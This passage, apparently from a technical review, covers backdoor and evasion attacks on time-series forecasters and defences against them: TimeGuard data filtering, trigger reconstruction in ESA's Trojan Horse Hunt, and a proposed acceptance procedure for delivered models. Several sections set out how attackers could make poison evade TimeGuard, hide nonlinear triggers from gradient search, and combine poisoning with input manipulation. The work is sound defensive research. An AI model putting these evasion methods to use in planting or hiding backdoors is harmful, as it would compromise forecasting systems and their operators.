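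Under the random trigger, however, TimeGuard's average triggered error on PEMS03 was 105. The clean models' forecasts were about 17 from the truth and 36 from the target, so the truth was at most about 53 from the target on average. If both studies measured distance in the same way on similar channels, TimeGuard's forecasts would be at least 52 from the truth on average, roughly three times the usual error.

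If this holds, TimeGuard stopped the random trigger from producing the attacker's pattern, but the trigger still ruined the forecast. A model trained on clean data might do no better, since the trigger overwrites the newest readings. The rating can't show whether this is so, because it compares TimeGuard only with an undefended, poisoned model. A more useful test would also report the error against the true future values on triggered inputs, for both the defended model and one trained on clean data. Nguyen and colleagues show a few example forecasts in which TimeGuard partly recovers the real trend, but these can't show how often this happens.

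### Which parts of TimeGuard matter

To find out what each part contributes, Nguyen and colleagues removed them one at a time. The results are for BackTime on PEMS03.

| Version | Clean error | Triggered error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TimeGuard | 18.048 | 39.303 | 0.808 |
| Whole windows instead of separate channels | 19.068 | 14.925 | 0.507 |
| No near-copy check in the first pool | 18.418 | 38.349 | 0.795 |
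| No backward check | 18.608 | 39.612 | 0.796 |
| Neither check in the first pool | 18.273 | 38.560 | 0.799 |
| Expansion by training loss alone | 20.081 | 22.918 | 0.586 |

The defence fails almost completely unless it treats the channels separately, which supports the explanation that whole-window methods overlook poison in a few channels. The distance check during the expansion is also very important.

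The two checks that build the first pool contribute much less. Dropping both lowered the rating by only 0.009, and by 0.016 against the random trigger, although Nguyen and colleagues call them critical. An operator short of time could probably leave out the backward network with little effect.

The paper also gives ablation results for the Manhattan trigger, but some of them look unreliable. Three of the SimpleTM results match the FEDformer results to the last digit, probably because of a copying error.

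In practice, an operator has to choose some settings without measuring the triggered error, because the trigger is unknown. The number of neighbours hardly mattered, with ratings between 0.805 and 0.809 over the range tested. The size of the candidate group matters more, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend making it at most 1.5 times as large as the planned pool.

### The cost in training time

TimeGuard increased average training time on PEMS03 by 58 per cent, from 2,134 to 3,372 seconds. PDB took 3,073 seconds and ESTI took 9,054. PEMS03 has about as many time steps as the traffic office's 90-day record and slightly more sensors. On similar hardware (a server with four workstation graphics cards), the office could therefore expect each retraining to take about 20 minutes longer with TimeGuard. TimeGuard does not slow down live forecasting, because it discards the backward network and the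 pools once training ends.

The extra training time grows with the number of channels. On the dataset with 2,352 channels, training took 22,259 seconds (6.2 hours) instead of 6,310 (1.8 hours). Nguyen and colleagues limit the computation by finding each window's nearest neighbours once and reusing them.

They also compared windows using TS2Vec, a network that learns to summarise time series, instead of comparing the readings directly. Training TS2Vec took about 80,000 seconds, and the rating on weather data under BackTime fell from 0.874 to 0.833.

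### Attackers who know about TimeGuard

An attacker who knows how TimeGuard works could try to make the poisoned windows less alike. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this would weaken the backdoor, and support the argument with a simplified model of a forecaster. The model predicts a weighted average of the futures in its training data, giving more weight to windows that resemble the current one. If $T(x)$ is the attacker's target for a triggered window $x$, the forecast $\hat y(x)$ satisfies

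$$\|\hat y(x)-T(x)\|\;\le\;\frac{N_{\text{other}}\,M\,\varepsilon}{N_{\text{poison}}\,e^{-\gamma s^2}}+L\,s$$

Here $s$ measures how far the poisoned training windows are from $x$, and $N_{\text{poison}}$ and $N_{\text{other}}$ are the numbers of poisoned and other windows. $M$ limits how far the other windows' futures can be from the target, and $\varepsilon$ is the similarity between $x$ and the closest of these other windows. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $L$ limits how quickly the target changes with the input. When the poisoned windows closely resemble the triggered window, $s$ is small and the forecast must be close to the target, as long as few other windows also resemble it.

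This is an upper limit on the attacker's error, so it shows that tightly clustered poison is sufficient for a strong backdoor, but not that it is necessary. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attacker can succeed with more varied poison.

In one such experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed BackTime's trigger network to make poisoned windows less alike and to make the target pattern predict the trigger, so that the backward check would pass. This attack was slightly weaker than ordinary BackTime on undefended models, with a triggered error of 15.3 instead of 14.2, but stronger against TimeGuard, where it lowered the triggered error from 39.3 to 30.6. On SimpleTM, the triggered error fell from 36.6 to 22.4, not far above that model's clean error of 17.7.

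Nguyen and colleagues call this a worst case, but they tried only three strengths for each of the two changes. They also name a weakness that the experiment doesn't exploit. If the trigger and target both look like common patterns, such as a steady rise in traffic, TimeGuard can't easily tell poisoned windows from clean ones. Rejecting all such windows would remove normal patterns that the model needs to learn.

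Delayed patterns could also evade the near-copy check. In TDBA, the attack by Liu and colleagues, the pattern can start five steps into the forecast, where TimeGuard's comparison gives readings almost no weight. The check might still detect similar triggers, but TDBA changes its triggers to fit the delay. TimeGuard's published tests do not include this attack.

Nguyen and colleagues did test BadTime's trigger, but under easier conditions than the attack assumes. They inserted the trigger into the dataset and then trained the models themselves, whereas in BadTime the attacker runs the training. TimeGuard reached a triggered error of 38.1 and PDB 37.9. TimeGuard's published rating is 0.847 and PDB's is 0.715, but TimeGuard's doesn't match the reported errors. Applying the paper's formula to each model's errors gives TimeGuard an average of about 0.73, only slightly ahead of PDB.

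The longest forecasts in the TimeGuard tests were 48 steps, while Xiang and colleagues' BadTime attack targets 720-step forecasts. The BackTime attack no longer worked well at 48 steps even on undefended models, so those tests provide little evidence about defending long forecasts against a stronger attack.

TimeGuard also worked on AutoTimes, a forecaster built from the language model LLaMA-7B. The defence raised the triggered error under BackTime from 6.0 to 32.8 and the clean error by 2 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a test on a foundation model, but they trained AutoTimes on the poisoned traffic data. An operator who downloads a pretrained forecaster and uses it unchanged, or buys a finished model from a contractor, has no training run in which to apply TimeGuard. They would have to look for a trigger in the model itself, the problem that Kotowski and colleagues set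 in their competition.

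## Checking a finished model for hidden triggers

An operator who receives a finished model can't filter its training data, but can run the model on any input and, with access to the weights, compute gradients. Trigger reconstruction uses this access to search for an input pattern that produces suspicious forecasts. The search resembles an evasion attack, except that the same pattern must produce such forecasts on many different windows.

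Auditors often have only the finished model to examine. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* notes that they may not be allowed to see the training data, or that a subcontractor may have trained the model elsewhere. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss a well-made backdoor.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described a reconstruction method for image classifiers. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so that a small patch is enough to move any image into the attacker's class. For each label $y$, they search for the smallest patch that does this:

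$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_x \ell\big(y,\;f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

Here $\Delta$ holds the patch's colours, $m$ sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, and $|m|$ is the patch's size. $\ell$ is the classification error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to keeping the patch small.

The next step is to compare the patch sizes. Suppose a classifier has five labels, and the smallest patches cover 40, 90, 100, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The anomaly index divides each patch's distance from the median by 1.4826 times that median distance, which gives the 40-pixel patch an index of 4.0. A patch that is smaller than the median and has an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

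All six backdoored classifiers in the tests had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. However, the method flagged 23 harmless labels in a backdoored face recognition model with 1,283 labels. In two other models, the recovered patch was six to eleven times smaller than the planted one and in a different place. Wang and colleagues explain that a model may not learn the exact trigger, and that the search removes any unnecessary part.

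A forecaster has no labels, so the auditor cannot find a patch for each label and flag one that is unusually small compared with the rest. A search will return some pattern for any forecaster, so the auditor needs another way to decide whether that pattern indicates a backdoor.

### The Trojan Horse Hunt

The European Space Agency's competition, held on the data science platform Kaggle from May to August 2025, tested trigger reconstruction on forecasting models. The 217 teams received 45 suspect models and one clean model. All were N-HiTS networks, which combine forecasts made at several time scales and are a candidate for use at the agency's operations centre. Each model takes 400 steps of three telemetry channels, or nearly three days of readings at ten-minute intervals, and predicts the next 400.

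Kotowski and colleagues made the suspect models by fine-tuning the clean one. They split the last tenth of a 14-year record into three parts. They trained on one clean part and one with a trigger added every 400 steps, then checked the result on the third part, which also contained triggers.

Each trigger was 75 steps long, or 12.5 hours, and affected up to three channels. Unlike BackTime's trigger, which replaces readings, it was added to them. Because the same pattern kept returning, the model learned to forecast another copy whenever it saw one. With $f$ for the suspect model, $f_c$ for the clean model and $T$ for the trigger,

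$$f(X)\approx f_c(X),\qquad f(X+T)\approx f_c(X)+T$$

In the worst case, Kotowski and colleagues warn, such false forecasts could send a spacecraft into safe mode again and again.

The competition organisers stopped training each model as soon as it responded properly to its trigger, and discarded triggers that a model failed to learn. The competition therefore tested trigger reconstruction only on backdoors that worked well. To check for false alarms, the organisers also included one model, number 37, with no backdoor.

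### From a rough candidate to a trigger

The best methods had the same main steps:

1. Find the channels that respond. The organisers' baseline method adds short spikes to each channel and keeps the channels where the forecast changes noticeably. Many teams instead searched all channels and set those without a clear response to zero at the end.
2. Optimise a candidate pattern, so that it changes the forecast strongly and the change looks like the pattern itself.
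3. Repeat the test with the candidate at several positions in the window. This made the two best solutions much more accurate, probably because it rules out patterns that work only at one position.
4. Refine the result by adjusting its height, shape and timing.

The second step contains a trap. Since the backdoor copies its trigger, an obvious approach is to look for a candidate $\delta$ that minimises the mismatch

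$$\big\|f(X+\delta)-\big(f(X)+\delta\big)\big\|$$

A candidate of all zeros makes this exactly zero, because it changes neither the input nor the forecast. The search then wrongly returns it as a perfect trigger.

The baseline avoids this by favouring candidates that are large and change the forecast a lot. The winner, a competitor called AmbrosM, divided the size of the effect by the mismatch:

$$\mathcal L(\delta)=-\frac{\|f(X+\delta)-f(X)\|}{\|f(X+\delta)-(f(X)+\delta)\|^{1.3}+0.0001}$$

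Lower scores are better. The all-zero candidate scores 0, the worst possible value. A candidate that moves the forecast by 1 scores about −2.5 if the mismatch is 0.5 and about −20 if it is 0.1.

AmbrosM first tried 35 simple shapes, such as steps and square waves, at five positions each. AmbrosM then applied 16 kinds of small adjustment, such as stretching or tilting, before using gradient descent to refine the pattern at random positions.

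### Feeding the response back in

AmbrosM also used a method that needs no loss function. Write the model's response to a candidate as

$$G(\delta)=f(X+\delta)-f(X)$$

The model adds a copy of the trigger to its forecast, so the true trigger $T$ is approximately a fixed point of $G$, meaning $G(T)\approx T$. AmbrosM searched for it by repeatedly replacing the candidate with the model's response to it.

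Suppose the auditor knows the trigger's shape but not its height, which is 10. If each response halves the error, a candidate of height 6 becomes 8, then 9, then 9.5, and approaches 10. If each response instead makes the error 1.5 times as large, a candidate of 9 becomes 8.5, then 7.75, and moves away. For a whole pattern, the error after one round is roughly

$$G(\delta)-T\approx J\,(\delta-T)$$

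where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $G$ at $T$. The method converges from a nearby start if every eigenvalue of $J$ has an absolute value below 1.

Zero is also a fixed point, so a poor candidate may converge to zero. AmbrosM found the method very effective on some triggers but still needed gradient descent to get closer to the best solution.

### How close the teams came

The competition measured the error of a reconstruction as

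$$E=\frac1{225}\sum_{i=1}^{225}\min\left(\frac{|T_i-\delta_i|}{R},\;1\right)$$

The 225 values cover 75 time steps in each of three channels. $R$ is the gap between the trigger's highest and lowest values, with zero included among the values. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and the worst possible score is 1. The final ranking used the average score over 30 models, and the other 15 models were used to give teams feedback during the competition.

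| Submission | Average error | Running time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 | – |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Popular public notebook | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| ESA Sports (second place) | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| AmbrosM (first place) | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

An all-zero answer scores well because many triggers leave one or two channels unchanged, and zero is correct for those channels. If the trigger is one full sine wave in a single channel, for example, an all-zero answer has an error of only 0.106. The share of the all-zero error that a method removes is a fairer measure. The baseline removed 13 per cent and AmbrosM removed 74 per cent.

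About half the teams beat the all-zero answer, and 34 per cent beat the baseline. Many of them did so using the public notebook, which the teams ranked 15th to 30th copied. The notebook used an evolutionary search, which changes candidates at random and keeps the better ones. Such a search needs only the model's forecasts, so an auditor could run one without the weights.

### Which triggers stayed hard

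Trigger 31, a tall square wave in two channels, was the hardest to reconstruct. The lowest error in any submission was 0.043. AmbrosM rounded its corners slightly, while ESA Sports smoothed it so much that it looked like a sine wave. The third-placed team, Shotte, got the shape right but made it far too small. Most of Shotte's reconstructions stayed within a height of 0.05.

ESA Sports also struggled with trigger 19, a rapid random oscillation, mainly because it smoothed every pattern after the search. AmbrosM and Shotte both reconstructed the trigger accurately. This is encouraging because nobody could have guessed the pattern, although AmbrosM chose starting shapes on the assumption that a person had designed the triggers. Smoothing removes noise from a simple trigger but can also erase a jagged one, so an auditor should keep the results from before and after smoothing.

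Trigger 20, a wave that swells and then fades, was hard to position accurately. The model responded almost equally to copies shifted by a few steps, so the search had many solutions of nearly equal quality. The organisers avoided more extreme cases, such as a single short peak. A small shift raises the competition error but matters less to an auditor, because the misplaced pattern still reveals the backdoor.

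The model without a backdoor puzzled many teams. AmbrosM's method stopped correctly, but ESA Sports' search never converged, so the team set the answer to zero by hand. Practically any nonzero answer for this model received the maximum error. Without the correction, ESA Sports' average error could have risen by up to one thirtieth, to 0.085, putting the team seventh.

An auditor can't make that correction without already knowing that the model is clean. The competition rules also said that every model contained a trigger, so the teams had to work out what it looked like rather than whether there was one. Only one of the 45 models was clean, so the results give almost no information about how often these methods would raise a false alarm.

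### The help an auditor would not have

The teams didn't know the triggers' shapes, the delay before the model responded, or how the organisers had planted the backdoors, but they had a lot of other help.

| What the teams had | What an auditor without it would lose |
|---|---|
| A clean model of the same design | A way to tell a backdoor from normal behaviour |
| Clean data | Trustworthy windows on which to test candidates |
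| The trigger's length | A search of manageable size |
| The knowledge that the model copies its trigger | The mismatch test and the fixed-point method |
| An example trigger | A guide to likely shapes and heights |
| Scores on 15 models, up to three times a day | Feedback for tuning the method |

An unknown length alone makes the search much longer. AmbrosM's method took about 17 minutes per model on a machine with two graphics processors. Running a separate search for each combination of 20 possible lengths and 20 possible delays would take almost five days per model.

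Nguyen and colleagues criticise the competition for assuming that a clean model is available. The two best teams' published loss functions use only the suspect model, so the teams might have reconstructed the triggers without a clean one. An auditor has more need of a clean model, because the auditor must judge whether a reconstructed trigger reveals a backdoor at all.

Consider a harmless forecaster that predicts that the next 400 steps will repeat the last 400. Whatever pattern the auditor adds to the input appears unchanged in the forecast, so every pattern is a fixed point, and AmbrosM's loss would rate all of them as excellent triggers. Real forecasters of periodic data may partly behave this way. The auditor should therefore subtract the ordinary response:

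$$D(\delta)=\big[f(X+\delta)-f(X)\big]-\big[f_c(X+\delta)-f_c(X)\big]$$

For the repeating forecaster and a clean copy of it, $D$ is zero for every pattern. $D$ is close to $T$ for the competition's triggers because the clean model did not respond significantly to them, which Kotowski and colleagues checked.

When a supplier delivers an update, the operator can compare it with the previous version. The comparison will miss any backdoor that both versions contain. It may also flag legitimate changes, such as a better response to new road works.

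Another option is to compare the weights of the two models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that tested backdoor detectors on image, language and other models, but not forecasters. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when clean reference models were available. Trigger reconstruction took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially on larger models.

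The Trojan Horse Hunt does not show whether comparing weights is the better method for forecasting models. The organisers had expected some leading teams to compare weights, but none of the teams that described their methods did. It is unclear whether others tried it and failed. Any update changes the weights, so a difference alone does not suggest a hidden trigger.

### Unknown responses and many channels

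BackTime's trigger and target pattern differ in length and shape, so the trigger is not a fixed point and a search for a copied pattern would probably miss it. The organisers recommend that future competitions include BackTime, BadTime and models with several triggers.

*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) offers a way to search without knowing the target. It deals with models that output numbers instead of labels, and looks for a trigger that moves many different inputs to nearly the same output. If the backdoor adds a pattern to the forecast, as in the competition, an auditor could adapt the idea by looking for a nearly constant *change* in the forecast:

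$$V(\delta)=\frac1H\sum_{\tau=1}^{H}\operatorname{Var}_X\big[f_\tau(X+\delta)-f_\tau(X)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, and the variance is over many clean windows. A low $V$ means the candidate has nearly the same effect on all of them. For BackTime, the auditor would instead subtract the traffic level just before the trigger, because the target pattern starts from that level.

The all-zero candidate is again a false solution, with $V=0$. Linear forecasters are also a problem, because a given change to the input shifts every forecast by the same amount. The auditor would have to look for a strong, steady response that the clean model does not share. Nobody appears to have published a test of this adaptation on forecasters.

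Having many channels may be a bigger obstacle. The competition's three channels can be combined in only seven ways, and each trigger has 225 values. The traffic office has 300 sensors, so even a four-step trigger over all of them has 1,200 values. Nguyen and colleagues found that a defence based on trigger synthesis barely weakened the backdoors when the attacker had poisoned only some of many channels. They suggest that optimising over every channel dilutes the gradient and smears the reconstructed trigger.

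Testing the sensors one at a time first would shrink the search, but a spike in one sensor may have no effect if the trigger needs dozens of sensors together. The auditor could instead test groups of sensors that normally rise and fall together, since BackTime generates similar triggers for similar sensors. BackTime also adapts its trigger to the preceding traffic readings, so there may be no single pattern to recover.

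### An acceptance procedure for a delivered model

No published study has tested a complete acceptance procedure for forecasters. The traffic office could combine the available methods as follows.

1. Ask the supplier for the weights, the model's design, the sources of the training data and a record of each training run. If the supplier also hands over the data, check them for poison. Store a checksum of the delivered file, so that the office can later confirm that it is running the model it tested.
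2. Measure the clean error on readings that the supplier never handled, separately for each sensor and each hour of the day. This can reveal general poisoning, and also a backdoor that uses the time of day as its trigger, which a search for input patterns would miss.
3. Choose a reference model. For an update, use the last accepted version. For a new model, train one of the same design on trusted readings.
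4. Test the search before relying on it. Plant known backdoors in 20 copies of the reference, with different lengths, delays, groups of sensors and target patterns, and retrain another 20 copies on clean data. Run the search on all 40 and use the results to set the alarm level. If it finds all 20 backdoors, the office can be 95 per cent confident that it finds at least 86 per cent of backdoors drawn from the same mix. The result says nothing about other kinds.
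5. Add spikes and steps to single sensors and to groups of related sensors in the delivered model's input. Look for responses that the reference does not share.
6. Run the full reconstruction on the suspicious sensors and on some random groups. Use several lengths, delays and positions, and include random starting patterns as well as simple shapes. Try both adding the candidate to the readings and replacing them with it.
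7. Check each candidate on windows that the search did not use. Compare its effect with that of random patterns of the same size, and with its effect on the reference.
8. Show the remaining candidates to a traffic engineer, who may recognise a football match or a road closure. Reese and colleagues found that models can also learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data. If a pattern could lead to a dangerous decision, the office should not use the model as delivered, even if nobody planted the pattern on purpose.
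9. Reject a model with an unexplained trigger, or have it retrained from a trusted version. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem, so a repaired model has to go through the whole procedure again and may still not be clean.
10. If the search finds nothing, accept the model provisionally. Run the previous version alongside it, investigate large disagreements before acting on the forecast, and repeat the procedure for every update.

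## Where the two threats overlap

An evasion attack on a backdoored forecaster can find the hidden trigger, because the most harmful small change to the input may be the trigger itself. A defence against one threat might therefore also protect against the other, but the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from image classifiers.

### A backdoor in four weights

The forecaster worked out by hand earlier predicts the last value plus the last change, so its weights are (0, 0, −1, 2). Suppose a supplier secretly adds a term with weights 2 × (1, −1, −1, 1). The poisoned model then has weights (2, −2, −3, 4). Given the readings 1, 2, 3 and 4, both models forecast 5. They agree on every straight line, because the hidden term equals

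$$2\big[(x_4-x_3)-(x_2-x_1)\big]$$

This is twice the difference between the last change and the first, which is zero on a steady trend.

Now let an attacker move each value by up to 0.5. The largest possible shifts in the forecast are

$$0.5\,(0+0+1+2)=1.5\quad\text{(clean)},\qquad 0.5\,(2+2+3+4)=5.5\quad\text{(poisoned)}$$

The attacker raises the first and last values by 0.5 and lowers the two middle ones by 0.5, which shifts the poisoned forecast by 5.5. This change is the supplier's trigger pattern, (1, −1, −1, 1), at half size. A tester who ran a single gradient step on this model would therefore find the backdoor even if they weren't looking for one.

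Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, put both threats into one optimisation problem for image classifiers. Adapted to forecasts, it reads

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,p\big)\Big]$$

$\Theta$ is the set of models that the attacker could pass off as the clean one, $S$ is the perturbation budget and $p$ is the target pattern. If the attacker can't alter the model, $\Theta$ contains only the clean model, and the attack is a targeted evasion attack. If $S$ contains only the zero change, the attacker has to poison the model so that it fails on chosen, unmodified inputs. For a backdoor, the same change $\delta$ must work on every window. Pang and colleagues describe a trigger as a universal perturbation, which is a change that works on many inputs.

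### Why a gradient search can miss the trigger

The linear backdoor is also fairly easy to notice. On a clean window whose last change exceeds its first by 1, the two models' forecasts differ by 2. A nonlinear model can hide a backdoor better. Suppose the supplier adds this term instead:

$$8\,\max\big(0,\;(x_4-x_3)-(x_2-x_1)-1.5\big)$$

The hidden term stays at zero until the last change exceeds the first by more than 1.5. On a window such as 10, 12, 13, 15, where the first and last changes are equal, independent random errors of up to 0.5 in each reading would activate it about once in 384 tries. The full trigger makes the difference 2, so the hidden term adds 4 and the forecast still shifts by 5.5.

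PGD misses this trigger if it starts from the unaltered window. The hidden term is flat there, so the gradient reflects only the clean weights, −1 and 2. PGD lowers the third reading and raises the fourth, which brings the difference to 1. The search stops at a shift of 1.5, and the model looks exactly as safe as the clean one. A random start succeeds only if it happens to raise the first reading by over 0.5 more than the second, a one in eight chance. With ten random starts, the tester has a 74 per cent chance of finding the trigger. If the trigger were spread over dozens of road sensors, the chance could be negligible.

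*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how an attacker can use a digital signature scheme to build a model with harmful inputs that no computationally efficient search can find. A failed gradient search therefore can't prove that a deep network has no backdoor.

### False alarms from clean models

Clean models have universal perturbations too. The best attack on the clean linear forecaster shifts the forecast by 1.5 on every window, and raising the newest readings may well raise a deep forecaster's output on most windows. An auditor who treated every universal perturbation as a trigger would reject clean models.

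As in trigger reconstruction, the auditor can compare the suspect model $f$ with a clean reference $f_c$, here under the same budget:

$$\rho=\frac{\max_{\delta\in S}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|}{\max_{\delta\in S}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|f_c(x+\delta)-f_c(x)\|}$$

For the linear pair, $\rho=5.5/1.5\approx3.7$. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, although a larger model or one with a longer input window may be more sensitive without having a backdoor. A low ratio is weaker evidence that a model is clean, because the search may have failed. For example, PGD started from the unaltered window would give a ratio of 1 for the model with the nonlinear hidden term.

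### What remains after a repair

Some attackers use an evasion attack to build the trigger, as TimeTrojan can do against classifiers. BackTime doesn't do this, but Lin and colleagues put the same kind of cap on its trigger values that evasion studies use.

A trigger that already shifts the clean model's forecast leaves less for the poisoning to add. In the linear example, the trigger shifts the clean forecast by 1.5 before any poisoning, and the hidden term adds another 4. If the operator later finds the hidden term and removes it completely, the trigger still shifts the forecast by 1.5, as much as the worst evasion attack within the same budget.

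How much harm remains after a backdoor is removed depends on the trigger. In the European Space Agency's competition, the clean model hardly responded to the triggers, so removing one of those backdoors should remove nearly all of the effect. With TimeGuard and the random trigger, much of the harm probably remained. If the repaired model has a larger error than a clean model on the same triggered windows, that suggests the repair is incomplete. An evasion defence would have to deal with the rest of the harm.

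### Protecting the live feed

Both attackers usually have to alter live readings, so the data feed is a good place to stop them. Each road sensor could send a short code with every reading, computed from the reading, the time and a secret key. The traffic office would recompute the code and reject any reading whose code doesn't match. This would block both backdoor triggers and evasion attacks that are added in transit, and the time stamp would expose replayed data.

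The codes can also protect training. If the office stores them with the readings, it can recheck them before each retraining and find values that somebody has overwritten in the archive. Nguyen and colleagues likewise advise operators to combine backdoor defences with ordinary security measures such as tracking where data came from.

Authentication can't detect false readings from a sensor that an attacker controls, because the sensor will compute a valid code for them. It also doesn't help when the trigger is an hour of the day or a normal event. Liu and colleagues, who designed the delayed attack TDBA, also suggest that an attacker could insert a trigger physically by controlling the traffic at an intersection, in which case the sensor readings would be accurate. A few slow drivers might create a dip on one ramp, but creating a precise pattern at 90 sensors would be very hard. An evasion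 attacker could use real cars in the same way, but would also have to work out a suitable change for the current traffic in time.

Checks on the readings themselves, such as comparing neighbouring ramps, can also hinder both attackers, but these checks won't catch a change small enough to pass for normal variation.

### Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that image classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations were more vulnerable to backdoor triggers, even though a trigger is a kind of perturbation. They poisoned 5 per cent of the training images by adding a small sticker to pictures that already belonged to the attacker's target class. The labels stayed correct, which makes this a clean-label attack. They then trained one network normally and another of the same design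 on images altered by PGD.

| Images | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
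| | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

A training method with provable guarantees had a similar effect, raising backdoor success on MNIST from 36.3 to 92.4 per cent.

Weng and colleagues explain this by the features that each network uses. An ordinary network can recognise a class from fragile details that a small perturbation destroys. Adversarial training makes those details unreliable, so the network depends more on sturdy features, and a sticker that always comes with the same label is a very sturdy one. This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training also made a much subtler trigger more effective. Removing the blue from a small region of the image worked on 33.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images after ordinary training and 72.4 per cent after adversarial training.

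In its published meta-review, NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, preferred the narrower claim that robust models more readily learn triggers consistent with the class label. When Weng and colleagues also changed the training labels, networks without adversarial training already gave the attacker's label to at least 98 per cent of test images carrying the sticker, so adversarial training had little room to increase the attack's success. In forecasting, BackTime overwrites the future that follows its trigger, which is closer to changing the label. The trade-off seems more relevant to an attacker who leaves the true future alone and inserts the trigger only before stretches that already resemble the target pattern.

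Weng and colleagues also report that adversarial training makes poisoned images harder to filter out but makes triggers easier to reconstruct and remove. On CIFAR-10, only 50.1 per cent of the images that one filter removed were poisoned when the network was adversarially trained, compared with 81.6 per cent for an ordinary network. The attack poisoned 5 per cent of all images, which is half of one of CIFAR-10's ten equal classes, so the filter did no better than picking images from that class at random. Trigger reconstruction and repair cut the success rate of a complex watermark trigger to 1.2 per cent in the adversarially trained network, compared with 39.3 per cent in the ordinary one.

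Both comparisons change the attack as well as the training method. The ordinary networks learned from poisoned images with false labels, and the adversarially trained networks learned from images with correct labels. The results therefore can't show how much of either difference comes from adversarial training.

### Why the training budget matters

Later work on images found that adversarial training can help against backdoors in some cases. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that training on spatially distorted images gave notable protection against common triggers that cover a patch of the image. The journal version reports that protection depends on the type and size of the training perturbations, and that the common types stop only certain triggers.

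The adversarial training formula suggests that adversarial training on poisoned data will make a backdoor tolerate small errors in the trigger, and this should apply to forecasters too. In a poisoned training window, the recorded "future" is the attacker's target pattern. Adversarial training alters the window slightly and still teaches the model to predict that pattern.

In a clean window, the effect depends on the budget. If the trigger changes readings by 10 vehicles and the budget is only 5, the training attack can't reproduce the trigger, so the model doesn't learn to ignore it. If the budget is 10 vehicles and covers enough sensors, PGD may find the trigger, because the backdoor makes it a very harmful change. The model then trains on the trigger followed by the true future, which contradicts the poisoned examples and should weaken the backdoor. The traffic office would have to test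 this, because a budget that large could also make ordinary forecasts worse.

Randomized smoothing carries over more directly, because its guarantee also covers a forecaster with a backdoor, but the limits can be as wide for triggers as for evasion attacks. For example, a trigger that changes 14 readings from each of two sensors by 5 vehicles has a length of about 26. With noise of 20 vehicles, the limits for the median forecast are then the 9th and 91st percentiles of the noisy forecasts. A BackTime trigger that changed four readings from each of 90 sensors by 10 vehicles would have a length of about 190, and the limits would be too wide to be useful to the office.

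### Attackers who use both routes

An attacker who controls both the model and the live feed can plant a larger hidden term in the model and make smaller changes to the readings, or the reverse. In the linear example, let the hidden term have weights $c\times(1,-1,-1,1)$. If each reading can change by $\varepsilon$, the largest shift is $\varepsilon(3+4c)$. The table shows what the attacker needs for a shift of 5.5.

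| Strength of the hidden term, $c$ | Change needed in each reading | Effect on a clean window whose last change exceeds its first by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (evasion only) | 1.83 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 4 |

Even a weak hidden term reduces the input change needed for an attack by 40 per cent. Increasing its strength from 2 to 4 gives a much smaller further reduction and doubles the disturbance to ordinary forecasts.

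Pang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image classifiers. Their attack alternates between altering an image with PGD (evasion) and retraining the model on ordinary data mixed with copies of that image (poisoning). In a skin cancer screening task, evasion alone reached an average confidence of about 0.25 in the attacker's chosen class when limited to a fifth of the image change it would need. Poisoning alone reached about 0.4 when limited to a fifth of its usual side effects on other images. The combined attack reached more than 0.8 under both limits.

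Some of the reported reductions in poisoning's side effects are small in absolute terms. On traffic signs, letting the attacker alter images by 5 per cent of the usual amount reduced the side effects by nearly half. But poisoning alone had lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, so the reduction was about 0.13 points.

The combined attack also still worked after adversarial training. After Pang and colleagues retrained the poisoned skin cancer models on adversarial images, PGD succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time even at its largest budget, while the combined attack succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time with a budget 30 times smaller. A tester who ran only PGD would have concluded that the retraining had worked fairly well.

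A defender who uses only one detector leaves the attacker a way round it. On a subset of ImageNet, when the attack relied more on changing the image, the detection rate of an input check rose from 0.17 to 0.53, but the rate of a model check fell from 0.63 to 0.44. Pang and colleagues therefore combined two backdoor detectors. They reconstructed a likely trigger from the model, added it to a harmless image, and mixed that image with each incoming one in different proportions. If the incoming image also contains a trigger, the model's output should stay steady whatever the proportions. The combination improved the F1-score by less than 0.2.

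Separate tests can miss a combined attack. With the nonlinear forecaster, changing only the first two readings has no effect on the forecast, changing only the last two shifts it by 1.5, and changing all four shifts it by 5.5.

### No direct evidence for forecasters

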